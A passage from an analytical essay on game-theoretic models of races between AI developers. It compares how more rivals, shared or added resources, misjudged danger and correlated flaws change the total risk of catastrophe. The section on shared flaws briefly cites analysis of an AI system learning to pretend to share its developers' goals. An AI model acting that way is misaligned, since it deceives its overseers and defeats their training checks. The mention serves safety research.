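### Would contestants reach the best equilibrium?

The main objection to Polborn's result is that it compares only the best equilibrium for each number of contestants. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium too. If all the others have chosen the maximum strength, a contestant that holds back reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the numerical example, every level of risk between the best equilibrium and the maximum is also an equilibrium. Extra rivals add safer equilibria, but the contestants could remain at the most dangerous one.

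Polborn's reason for choosing the best equilibrium comes from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which studied public goods whose supply depends on the smallest contribution. For example, a ring of sea walls protects an island only as well as its lowest section. Hirshleifer argued that people in such cases would naturally coordinate on the best equilibrium, because everyone prefers it.

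Polborn adds that only the best equilibrium remains if contestants move one after another. The first can choose the strength that equilibrium requires, knowing that those who follow will do best to match it. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) offers some support for the importance of taking turns. Players who moved in sequence behaved much as the theory predicted, while those who moved at the same time did so only partly. For the argument to apply to AI developers, each company must be able to see how much restraint the others have exercised, which is harder than seeing what they have released.

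When contestants choose at the same time, one that shows restraint risks that the others will not. In Polborn's example with a decisiveness of 30, suppose each contestant can choose only the strength in the best equilibrium or one that carries a 90 percent risk. With two contestants, restraint is the better choice if the other is at least 1 percent likely to show it too. A reckless rival would probably leave no prize to win, so a contestant loses little by holding back. With ten contestants, restraint is the better choice only if each of the other nine is at least 54 percent likely to choose it, because one reckless rival makes everyone else's restraint useless and a larger field is more likely to contain one.

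More rivals can therefore make the best equilibrium safer but harder to reach. Coordination experiments show how severe this difficulty can be. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, compiled results from a game where each player chooses a number from 1 to 7 and the lowest number in the group affects everyone's earnings. If all choose 7, each earns 90 cents. If all choose 1, each earns 30 cents. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 loses 30 cents.

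By the fifth round, the lowest number was 7 in 86 percent of pairs but only 18 percent of groups of three. It was never 7 in the 24 groups of six or more, and in nearly all of those someone had chosen 1.

Relying on others is riskier in that game than in Polborn's example. In a pair, a player does better choosing 7 than 1 only if its partner is at least 50 percent likely to choose 7. In a group of twelve, each of the others must be at least 94 percent likely to choose 7. Contestants who value survival ten times as much as the prize have more reason to try restraint, even if they aren't sure the others will.

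Weber also found that how a group grows matters. He began with pairs, who soon learned to choose high numbers, and then added players until each group had twelve. When newcomers could see the group's earlier results, three of nine groups were still coordinating on 7 at full size, and two others kept a lower level of cooperation. All three groups whose newcomers could not see the results fell to 1, as did all five that started with twelve players. A field that grows slowly from a careful pair may therefore stay careful more often than one where many contestants start together, provided newcomers know how the others have behaved.

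Groups also find it harder to avoid a shared loss when they are unsure of the threshold. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, put people in groups of ten and gave each of them 20 tokens. In the weakest-link version, everyone lost 15 euros unless every member contributed at least a threshold number of tokens. Groups usually reached the threshold when they knew it was 15. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, almost every group fell short, even though they would have been certain to avoid the loss if every member had contributed all 20 tokens. Letting the players announce non-binding pledges in advance improved their chances.

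Polborn's contestants also face an unknown threshold, so this is a reason to doubt that a large group of them would reach the best equilibrium without communicating. But neither experiment offered a prize for being less careful than the others, so they test coordination, not the dilution effect.

### Where the pull toward risk peaks

Choosing among equilibria is less of a problem under added-up risk, because a contestant that takes more care reduces total risk even if nobody else does. It therefore has a reason to be careful when everyone else is reckless.

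Suppose contestants compete under the logit rule, and each bears in full the danger that it adds. The ratio of the benefit of a small increase in effort, k(n − 1)V/n², to the potential loss, B + V/n, is each contestant's pull toward risk:

k(n − 1)V / (n(V + nB)).

This is the left side of Polborn's condition with k in place of m. Apart from the discount for arriving late, the incentive in Gan's model takes the same form when each company's danger stays fixed as others enter. The results match because in both models a contestant that takes a small extra risk raises its own chance of death by the full amount of that risk.

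Adding a rival reduces both the benefit and the potential loss, so the pull weakens only if the benefit falls by a larger percentage. Going from two contestants to three reduces the benefit by 11 percent. When V/B is 0.1, the potential loss falls by less than 2 percent, so the pull weakens. When V/B is 8, the potential loss falls by 27 percent, from 5 to 3.67 times the survival stake, so the pull strengthens.

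Neither Polborn nor Gan gives a general formula for the peak, but it follows from the expression above. Treating n as a continuous number and setting the rate of change to zero gives n² − 2n = V/B, so the pull is greatest at

n = 1 + √(1 + V/B).

The pull peaks at three contestants when V/B is 3, four when it is 8, and eleven when it is 99. Adding one contestant to a race of n reduces the pull if V/B is less than n² − n − 1. A third contestant therefore makes the others more careful if V/B is below 1, a fourth if below 5, a fifth if below 11, and a sixth if below 19.

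The table shows the pull in units of k.

| Contestants | V/B = 0.1 | V/B = 1 | V/B = 8 | V/B = 99 | B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

Even past the peak, contestants are more careful than they would be in a race between two only if their number exceeds 2 + V/B. When V/B is 8, each of ten contestants is as careful as each of two, and adding an eleventh makes them more careful than that. When V/B is 99, there must be more than 101 contestants.

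If B is zero, the pull is k(n − 1)/n, which rises with every new contestant. A contestant with no survival stake can lose only its share of the prize, and that share shrinks faster than the benefit of taking risks.

Enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, is one reason V/B might be high. Their measure of it, e, corresponds to a V/B of e/(1 − e), which is 1 when e is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. So if contestants consider a rival's victory almost as bad as a disaster, there would have to be very many of them before an extra one made them more careful. A company with a small existing business and a chance at an enormous market could also have a high V/B, unless the people running it put a high value on their own lives.

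The formula describes small steps, so it can miss problems caused by large leaps here too. Beyond the peak, each step that raises a contestant's chance of winning makes the next step more worthwhile, as if the contestant faced fewer rivals. Unless the danger also grows faster with each step, the contestants will not all stay at the same moderate level of risk.

Gan finds the same boundary when he asks how companies that start out level respond if one of them slows down slightly. The others slow down too if V/B is above n(n − 2) and speed up if it is below, and setting V/B equal to n(n − 2) gives the formula for the peak. When one company slows down, each of the others has a better chance of winning, much as if there were slightly fewer rivals. Past the peak, having fewer rivals increases the incentive to take risks.

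The peak formula also assumes that a new rival doesn't change the prize or anyone else's resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies increases the danger.

### Why winner-only risk removes the effect

Polborn notes that in the 2013 model one team succeeds and the others stop, whereas in his own model every contestant ends up with a working technology and any of them can cause the disaster.

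Under winner-only risk, the danger that a contestant adds matters only if it wins, and it then has both the survival stake B and the full prize V to lose. Its expected loss from each unit of added danger is therefore proportional to (B + V)/n, compared with B + V/n when it bears the danger whether or not it wins.

The benefit is the same as before, so under the logit rule the pull toward risk is

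k × V/(V + B) × (n − 1)/n.

Only the last factor depends on the number of contestants, rising from 1/2 with two contestants to 2/3 with three and 9/10 with ten. Going from two to ten still reduces the benefit of a small step by 64 percent, but it reduces the expected harm by 80 percent. More rivals therefore make everyone less careful, however high the survival stake.

The difference is large even in Polborn's example, where V/B is only 0.1 and decisiveness is 30. If only the winner's technology could cause the disaster, total risk would rise from 58 percent with two contestants to 65 percent with three, 69 percent with five and 71 percent with ten. When any contestant can cause it, total risk in the best equilibria falls from 42 percent with two contestants to 40 percent with three, 38 percent with five and 34 percent with ten.

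If the survival stake is zero, the pull is k(n − 1)/n whether or not losers can also cause the disaster, so each contestant responds to an extra rival in the same way. Polborn's result therefore needs both parts of his assumption, that contestants have something to lose besides the prize and that their own carelessness threatens it even when somebody else wins.

Gan's main version only partly meets that second requirement, because each company contributes 1/n of the total danger. The 1/n share multiplies the pull by n, giving k(n − 1)V/(V + nB), which rises with every new company.

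For AI developers, the effect of an extra rival depends largely on what happens to the companies that fall behind. If they stop work or use the leader's system, their own carelessness soon stops mattering, and the race is close to winner-only risk. If they keep running systems powerful enough to cause a disaster, each still has to fear its own mistakes after losing. An extra rival could then make developers more careful, if they value survival enough.

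## Does it matter whether new rivals bring their own resources or split a fixed pool?

A new rival can bring its own resources or take a share of what its competitors already have. Suppose three companies have 100,000 chips each. A fourth may arrive with another 100,000, bringing the industry's total to 400,000, or it may take chips from the other three, leaving all four with 75,000 each. Either way, each of the original three becomes less likely to win. But in the second case each also has fewer chips, so it can keep up its old pace only by taking chips from other work, possibly safety.

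Real entrants often bring some resources of their own and take others from a shared pool. A new AI company may bring new money but hire its researchers from existing companies and buy chips those companies would have bought. The supply of chips and experienced researchers is close to fixed over a few months but can grow a lot over several years.

The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Polborn can't show whether it matters if new rivals bring their own resources or split a fixed pool, because neither model limits contestants' resources.

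### When rivals split a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited amount of resources between speed and safety. Shifting resources from speed to safety lowers the risk of disaster, but it delays AGI and reduces the firm's chance of reaching it first.

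They find that fragmentation, in which more firms share the same total resources, shifts those resources towards speed. The industry as a whole goes faster, and the conditional risk of disaster (the risk that AGI proves disastrous once somebody has built it) rises.

They also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained why in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. The school suggests this could explain why some AI company leaders warn about the technology while pushing hard to develop it.

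If every firm gets more resources, AGI always comes sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also lower the conditional risk, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise that risk.

### A small example

A simpler model can produce the same pattern. Each of n firms has y units of resources and gives a share a of them to speed and the rest to safety. A firm's yearly chance of reaching AGI is proportional to the amount it gives to speed. If it gets there first, disaster follows with probability a. The winner gains 1 if there is no disaster, and every firm loses 1 if there is one. Firms discount the future at, say, 5 percent a year, and one unit of resources given to speed yields a yearly chance of success equal to that rate.

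In a symmetric equilibrium, a solves

(3n − 1)ya² + (4 − (n − 1)y)a = 1.

Since somebody always reaches AGI in the end, a is also the total risk. The table gives it in percent.

| Firms | 1 unit each | 10 units each | 10 units split among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 30.8 | 29.1 |

Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives is (1 − a)/n − a, its expected share of the prize minus its expected loss from a disaster. This is positive with two firms, zero with three and negative with more, so the critical number is three. More generally, for a prize V and a survival stake B, the critical number is 2 + V/B, so a bigger prize lets more firms join before they all expect to lose from AGI.

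Firms still have a reason to stay when there are more of them than the critical number. With five firms and one unit each, a firm expects to lose 0.12 when AGI arrives. If it dropped out, it would expect to lose 0.26, because it would have no chance at the prize and the other four would have a 26 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Discounting explains why extra resources help firms when there are two of them and harm them when there are five. With two firms, each expects AGI to be good for it on average, so it has a reason to hurry. Extra resources shorten the wait whatever the firms do, so each loses less by adding a little more safety. With five firms, each expects AGI to be bad for it and has a reason to hold back, because waiting is a benefit. But if the others have ample resources, AGI will come soon anyway. Holding back then delays it very little, so each firm moves towards speed.

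Adding a firm that brings its own resources is the same as splitting the old pool among one more firm and then topping everyone up to their former size. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results, the split raises the conditional risk. If the number of firms is above the critical number, topping up raises it further, so a newcomer with its own resources should be worse than one that only divides the existing pool. If the number is below, topping up lowers the risk, which should undo at least part of the harm from the split.

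UChicago Harris describes the finding more broadly, saying that the race becomes riskier as more firms enter. That claim doesn't follow from the result on fragmentation alone, because firms entering a small field may add to the pool of resources. It does hold in the small example, where going from two firms to ten raises the risk in every column, and by more than any change in resources does.

### Why Polborn's two models disagree

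Polborn is one of the economists who found this result. In his 2025 model, however, each contestant after the second makes the others more careful, if the contestants value survival enough and settle on the best equilibrium.

Unlike the 2026 model, the 2025 model has no budget, so each contestant can be as strong in a field of ten as in a field of two. In the 2026 model, safety and speed use the same scarce resources, so when more firms share a fixed pool, each has less for both.

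The two models also differ in how the disaster comes about. In the 2025 model, a contestant's own technology can still ruin it after it loses the prize, while the firms in the 2026 model compete to reach AGI first.

Because these assumptions changed together, the two results don't isolate the effect of the budget. The small example suggests that the race to be first may matter more than the budget. In it, five firms with ten units each take more risk than two firms with ten units each, even though the firms don't split a fixed pool. Armstrong and colleagues found this effect of winner-only risk in 2013.

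### When each rival brings its own

Gan studies entrants that bring their own resources. Each company has its own computing power, which doubles every six months no matter how many rivals it has. He notes that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study a different case, in which rivals split a fixed pool of resources.

His model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between its customers and research that makes its systems more capable. A company that puts half its computing power into research gets through this period in 18 months.

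Slowing down makes a company safer because knowledge about safety builds up month by month, so the company knows more when it reaches each level of capability. But it also adds risk, because the company spends longer running dangerous systems at each level. Gan measures both effects as changes in accumulated danger, which is the monthly risk of disaster added up over the whole period. For instance, a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which gives about an 11 percent probability of disaster.

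When companies put half their computing power into research, a month of delay lowers accumulated danger by 10.8 percentage points through extra knowledge and raises it by 2.6 through longer exposure. Gan calls the net reduction, a little over 8 points, the value of a month. In his scenario, this value is lower for companies already going slowly.

In equilibrium, companies develop at the pace where the value of a month equals a hurdle:

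Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A company gains by slowing down if a month is worth more than this, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

The r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. A month's delay postpones everything that the company hopes to own.

N is the number of companies, and it multiplies r because each company contributes only 1/N of the danger. If only one of three companies delays by a month, it removes a third of the danger that a joint delay would remove. A month's joint delay therefore has to be worth 0.75 percent before one company's delay makes up for a loss of 0.25 percent.

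The rest of the hurdle is what a company expects to lose by falling behind. Decisiveness, κ, is 0.075 a month, so each month of lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. The factor N − 1 is the number of rivals that could take the prize from the company. Gan uses π for the prize as a share of everything the companies together stand to lose, V/(V + NB). With a prize V of 3 and a survival stake B of 1, π is 60 percent for two companies, 50 percent for three and 43 percent for four.

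Suppose one of three evenly matched companies considers a month's delay. Its chance of winning would fall by 1.7 percentage points, reducing the payoff it expects if no disaster happens by 0.05 from 2, or 2.5 percent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Since its own delay removes only a third of the value of a month, that value must be at least three times the loss, or 8.3 percent, to justify the delay.

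The table gives the hurdle, the share of computing power used for research and the total risk, all in percent. In the left half, each company contributes 1/N of the danger. In the right half, each company's danger at a given pace is the same as with three companies, however many there are. Except in the three-company row, the research shares and total risks on the right are new calculations from Gan's equations.

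| Companies | Hurdle, danger divided | Research | Total risk | Hurdle, danger fixed per company | Research | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 11 | 53 | 7.5 | 34 | 56 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95 | 81 | 8.0 | 44 | 83 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 95 | 81 | 7.5 | 34 | 87 |

Gan proves that when the companies divide the danger, the hurdle rises with every entrant, for any prize, survival stake, discount rate and decisiveness. The prize's share of the total stakes, π, falls as companies join, but N − 1 rises faster than π falls.

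Going from two companies to three raises the hurdle by about two thirds but increases research more than fourfold, because the value of a month rises only slowly as companies speed up. With four companies, the hurdle is higher than the value of a month at any pace, so they put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research.

Total risk rises by only 6 points between three companies and four, even though research nearly doubles. In Gan's model, doubling the computing power in research speeds up progress by only about 40 percent. Computing power also grows quickly, so a company that hurries does more of its work before the largest increases arrive. Because of both effects, the period shortens only from 18 months to 14.6.

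### How much of the increase comes from dividing the danger

The private benefit of speed hardly changes as companies join. Getting a month ahead is worth 2.50 percent of a company's expected payoff when there are two companies, 2.75 percent when there are three and 2.66 percent when there are four. These figures include discounting. The hurdle doubles between two companies and four mainly because Gan multiplies these percentages by the number of companies, N, to account for each company's shrinking share of the danger.

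He also calculates what three companies would do if each counted all the danger its research adds. They would put 3.1 percent of their computing power into research rather than 50 percent, and total risk would be 33 percent rather than 75 percent. If speed instead had no effect on who wins, research would fall to 0.33 percent and total risk to 12 percent. In this scenario, then, companies race fast only when speed helps them win and each counts only part of the danger it adds.

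Gan assumes that a company's danger shrinks when another company enters. The purpose is to isolate the strategic effect of extra rivals, and Gan says the assumption is not an estimate of how a real entrant would change the danger. It is hard to see why the danger would shrink if the entrant started up elsewhere with its own chips. The assumption would make more sense if the entrant took over part of the others' work, which is closer to splitting a pool.

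The right half of the table better fits a newcomer that brings its own resources. The discounting part of the hurdle stays at 0.75 percent for any number of companies. The contest part is 6.8 percent with two companies, peaks at 7.5 with three, as the peak formula predicts when V/B is 3, then falls to 7.2 with four and 6.8 with five. A fourth company therefore makes the others slow down a little, and a fifth makes them slow down more. Total risk still rises from one company to five because each newcomer adds more danger than the others remove, though Gan has not proved that this holds in general.

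### What the percentages rest on

Gan's inputs are judgements about a scenario, not estimates of how real companies behave. The AI Futures Project's scenario supplies the 75 percent risk, the 18 months, and a 40 percent risk if regulators allow companies to proceed only after outside assessors have judged the danger. The 40 percent figure determines how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan assumed how much of the danger comes from running systems rather than training new ones, and how much of it comes late in the period.

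Some of these choices matter a lot. If the contest is half as decisive as he assumed, three companies put 8 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50, and total risk falls to 49 percent. If it is twice as decisive, three companies already race at the 95 percent ceiling, so a fourth couldn't make them go any faster. If safety research is a quarter less productive than he assumed, three companies also race at the ceiling, and total risk is 89 percent.

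He also tried a full-speed risk of 25 percent. In 2022, a group of forecasters called Samotsvety gave that probability to misaligned AI taking over by 2100. He again set decisiveness to the value at which three companies put half their computing power into research, so the model can't confirm that companies would race that hard.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, but it depends on the value of a month rising as companies speed up, as it does in his main scenario. If the same danger is packed into nine months, the value of a month peaks when companies put 16 percent of their computing power into research. It falls beyond that because a company that moves faster gets through a very dangerous period sooner.

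### Splitting the pool in Gan's model

The two kinds of entry are easier to compare within one model. In Gan's equations, cutting a company's computing power by a quarter slows it exactly as much as cutting its research share by a quarter. This makes it possible to divide his three companies' computing power among more companies, which Gan doesn't do.

If the companies also divide the danger, total risk is 79 percent with four companies, 76 percent with five and 68 percent with ten. When newcomers bring their own computing power, it is 81 percent in all three cases. Four or more companies already put all they can into research, so splitting the pool leaves each with less and slows the race. From four companies on, splitting the pool among more companies makes this race safer, although three companies are still much more dangerous than two.

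If each company's danger is fixed, splitting the pool at first changes neither the companies' pace nor the total risk, because smaller companies can make up for their size by putting a larger share of their computing power into research. Four full-sized companies would each put in 44 percent. Four companies that are a quarter smaller would each put in 58 percent, which gives them the same pace and the same total risk, 83 percent.

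This is the same shift towards speed that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, but it does less harm here because of two of Gan's assumptions. He fixes the share of computing power for safety, so the extra computing power for racing comes from serving customers. He also assumes that a small company learns as much from spending 5 percent on safety as a large company does from spending the same share. If smaller companies took the computing power from safety instead, or learned more slowly with less of it, total risk after splitting the pool would be higher than these figures. Safety spending has a large effect in the model. When each of three full-sized companies raises it from 5 to 10 percent of its computing power, total risk falls from 75 to 67.5 percent, even though they respond by racing faster.

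## Can total risk rise even when each contestant is more careful?

When the contestants' risks add up, total risk can rise even if every contestant becomes more careful after a rival enters, because the rival is another source of danger. Three AI projects that each carry an independent 5 percent chance of disaster have a total risk of about 14 percent, while ten such projects have a total risk of about 40 percent. Each of the ten would have to cut its own risk to about 1.5 percent to bring the total back to 14 percent.

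Independent risks are easier to combine as hazards, because hazards add up. A project with hazard h avoids disaster with probability exp(−h), so a 5 percent chance of disaster corresponds to a hazard of 0.051. If n projects have the same hazard, they all avoid disaster with probability exp(−nh). When a newcomer is as careful as everyone else, total risk stays the same only if each existing contestant's hazard falls by a third when the third contestant enters, by a quarter when the fourth does, and by a tenth when the tenth does. If hazards fall, but by less than this, each project is safer than before but total risk rises.

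### How much more careful do contestants become?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race with any number of contestants, each with its own independent chance of causing a disaster. However, the paper focuses on how the price of computing power affects safety. It derives its results for two contestants and doesn't examine the effect of adding a third.

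In a simpler model, which doesn't come from any published paper, contestants compete under Tullock's rule with decisiveness m. Each contestant's effort creates a hazard proportional to that effort raised to the power q. If q is 2, doubling effort quadruples the hazard. The prize V and the survival stake B are the same for everyone.

Suppose all the contestants make equal efforts and one of them raises its effort by 1 percent. Its hazard, h, rises by q percent, which lowers everyone's chance of survival by qh percent. Its own chance of winning rises by m(n − 1)/n² percentage points, which raises the payoff it expects if no disaster happens by m(n − 1)V/(n(V + nB)) percent. In equilibrium the two percentages are equal, so

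h = (m/q) × (n − 1)V / (n(V + nB)) for each contestant, and

nh = (m/q) × (n − 1)V / (V + nB) for all of them together.

Each contestant's hazard is proportional to the pull toward risk described earlier, so once the field is large enough, it falls as more rivals join. The total hazard still rises with every new contestant, whatever the values of V and B, and approaches mV/(qB) as the field grows.

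The table shows the case where V equals B and m equals q.

| Contestants | Hazard of each | Total hazard | Total risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 39 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 49 |
| 10 | 0.082 | 0.818 | 56 |

Each of ten contestants is about half as dangerous as each of two, but total risk is about twice as high.

When contestants value survival more, total risk is lower, but it still rises with the number of contestants. If the survival stake is ten times the prize, going from two contestants to ten lowers each one's hazard from 0.024 to 0.009 but raises total risk from 4.7 to 8.5 percent. Under weakest-link risk, where the least careful contestant determines the total, the same drop in each contestant's hazard would have reduced total risk.

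The pattern also holds if precaution costs money. In Jensen and colleagues' model, contestants buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Suppose that both improve with the square root of the computing power used for them, that safety becomes harder in proportion to performance, and that each contestant loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. If each of two contestants then carries a risk of 8.7 percent, each of three also carries 8.7 percent, and each of five carries 7.8 percent. Total risk, newly calculated from their equations, is 17 percent with two contestants, 24 percent with three and 33 percent with five.

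### Why the contest rule matters

Under the logit rule, the extra care can outweigh the extra numbers. Suppose the hazard rises with the square of effort. Each additional unit of effort then adds more danger than the last, but it improves the chance of winning by the same amount whether the contestants are all making large efforts or small ones. In equilibrium, effort is proportional to the pull toward risk, and each contestant's hazard is proportional to the square of that pull. The total hazard is therefore proportional to

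n × [(n − 1)V / (n(V + nB))]².

In the next table V again equals B, and the scale makes total risk with two contestants the same as under Tullock's rule.

| Contestants | Hazard of each | Total risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 39 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 42 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 41 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 33 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 22 |

Total risk peaks at four contestants and then falls. With twenty, it is lower than with two.

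The two rules reward small efforts differently. Under Tullock's rule only the ratio of efforts matters, so when everyone is making a small effort, a small increase has a large effect on a contestant's chance of winning. As dilution leads contestants to reduce their effort, each unit of effort becomes more valuable, which limits how far they cut back. In a large field, doubling the number of contestants roughly halves each one's hazard, so the total barely changes. The logit rule has no such limit, so doubling the number cuts each hazard to about a quarter and the total to about half.

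The number of contestants at which total risk peaks depends on the other assumptions. The peak is at six instead of four if the hazard rises with the cube of effort, or if it rises with the square but the prize is three times the survival stake. With the squared hazard, the peak is at three even if the prize is trivial compared with survival, so adding a third contestant always raises total risk in that case.

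Another condition for total risk to keep falling is that the contest is the only reason to hurry. The companies in Gan's model also lose from delay because they discount future payoffs, and that loss doesn't shrink as rivals join. Each company therefore accepts some minimum hazard however many rivals it has, so the total rises once there are enough companies.

Which rule is more realistic depends on what happens to a contestant that falls behind. In war, Hirshleifer thought, the ratio of forces would matter on a uniform battlefield where both sides are well informed and never tire. The difference would matter where the weaker side has refuges or the victor becomes exhausted, so that the loser keeps something. By that reasoning, Tullock's rule suits an AI market where customers can easily compare products and switch to the strongest, while the logit rule suits one where a slow, careful company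 keeps some loyal customers or a protected home market.

*The n-player Hirshleifer contest* studies logit contests without a disaster and finds that, as the contest becomes more decisive, at least two contestants keep competing hard while any others eventually drop out. If the same happens when there is a disaster, extra contestants would add little danger, provided that those who give up on the prize also stop doing dangerous work.

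### The most optimistic judge of danger

All these calculations assume that contestants know how dangerous their choices are. If they have to estimate the danger, a larger field is more likely to include someone who badly underestimates it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this is a problem even without any rivalry. They imagine several people who could each take an action that affects everyone, such as cooling the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain independent random errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. If each person has a probability p of wrongly going ahead with a harmful action, the probability that at least one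 of N people does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value of the action is −1 and the errors in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. A person acting alone goes ahead 16 percent of the time. With four people, at least one goes ahead 50 percent of the time, and with ten, 82 percent. The chance rises even though nobody has become more careless or selfish. The average estimate is still about right, but whether the action happens depends on the highest one.

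One historical example is the arrival of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but Thomas Austin, a landowner who reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, did so in 1859. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

People who understand the problem can correct for it. A person's decision to go ahead changes the outcome only if everyone else has decided against it, and the others' reluctance suggests that this person's estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before a person acts on it, assuming that the true values of possible actions average zero and vary as much as the errors in people's estimates. The estimate should be above 0.54 when there are two people and above 1 when there are four.

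This correction can more than make up for the larger number of judges. If four people follow the rule, at least one of them goes ahead with an action worth −1 9 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for one person. At least one also goes ahead with an action worth +1 more often, 94 percent of the time instead of 84, because four estimates contain more information than one.

However, each person must know roughly how many others could act and must trust them to be equally cautious. Contestants in a race also have a reason to ignore the correction, because holding back lowers their chance of winning.

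Estimates of the danger from AI differ enough for the curse to apply. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent, while between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. If the people deciding whether to build a dangerous system disagree this much, the decision may fall to one of the more optimistic among them.

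Fear of disaster can also make a contestant hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two contestants. If a contestant believes its own system is safer than its rival's, then the worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to launch first. The contestants most worried about disaster and about their rivals' standards therefore race the fastest, an effect the paper calls the "unilateralist's curse".

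One objection to the original argument is that people who acted against the prevailing view have often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, and accept that it is unclear whether history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. But they reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse partly corrected an opposite bias. History is also a poor guide to disasters that would harm everyone, because the benefits of dissent can accumulate only if people survive the mistakes.

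### When projects share the same flaws

The figure of 40 percent for ten projects assumes their dangers are independent. If all ten would fail in the same circumstances, total risk would be 5 percent, the same as for one. Polborn's weakest-link model is an example of this extreme case, because all his contestants face the same unknown threshold.

Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose all the projects share a method with a 4 percent chance of a fatal flaw, and each also has about a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in some way of its own. Each project still carries a 5 percent risk, but the total risk is 7 percent with three projects and 13.5 percent with ten.

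*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives some reason to expect shared flaws. It examines which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Three of the cheaper techniques train a system on human ratings, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from someone less capable than the system. The same five conditions could defeat all three. One is that the system learns early on to pretend to share its developers' goals. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests of real systems.

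Shared flaws raise the risk when a system relies on several layers of protection. If ten layers each have a 10 percent chance of failing and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the risk is one in ten billion if they fail independently and 10 percent if they always fail together. Shared flaws lower the total risk when there are separate projects and any one of them could cause a disaster. If ten projects each have a 10 percent chance of failing, the total risk is about 65 percent if they fail independently and 10 percent if they always fail together.

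Shared flaws can therefore make every project more dangerous, because its backup protections fail together, while reducing the danger that one more project adds. They also reduce how much one project's care lowers total risk. If three projects each had an independent 5 percent risk and one eliminated its own, total risk would fall from 14.3 to 9.8 percent. If the projects shared the 4 percent flaw, the same change would lower total risk only from 7 to 6 percent, because the other two would still be using the flawed method.

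*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, both get a question wrong, they often give the same answer, even if different companies developed them. This was more common when the models shared a developer or underlying design, and when both were more accurate. On one set of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

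Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They measured how similar 38 models' writing was by how much a compression program could shorten each pair's combined texts, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement, pairs with the most similar writing scored 0.167 and pairs with the least similar writing scored 0.086, so even very different models were more likely than chance to fail together.

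A wrong answer on a test is very different from a disaster, so these figures can't be used directly to calculate total risk. But they are a reason to doubt that different companies' systems will fail independently.

The people judging the danger can also make the same errors, especially if they rely on AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors in Bostrom and colleagues' example had a correlation of 0.77, the chance that somebody wrongly goes ahead would be 29 percent instead of 50 with four judges, and 39 percent instead of 82 with ten. Extra judges would then add less risk, but they would also be less useful for checking one another.

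### What a different method might add

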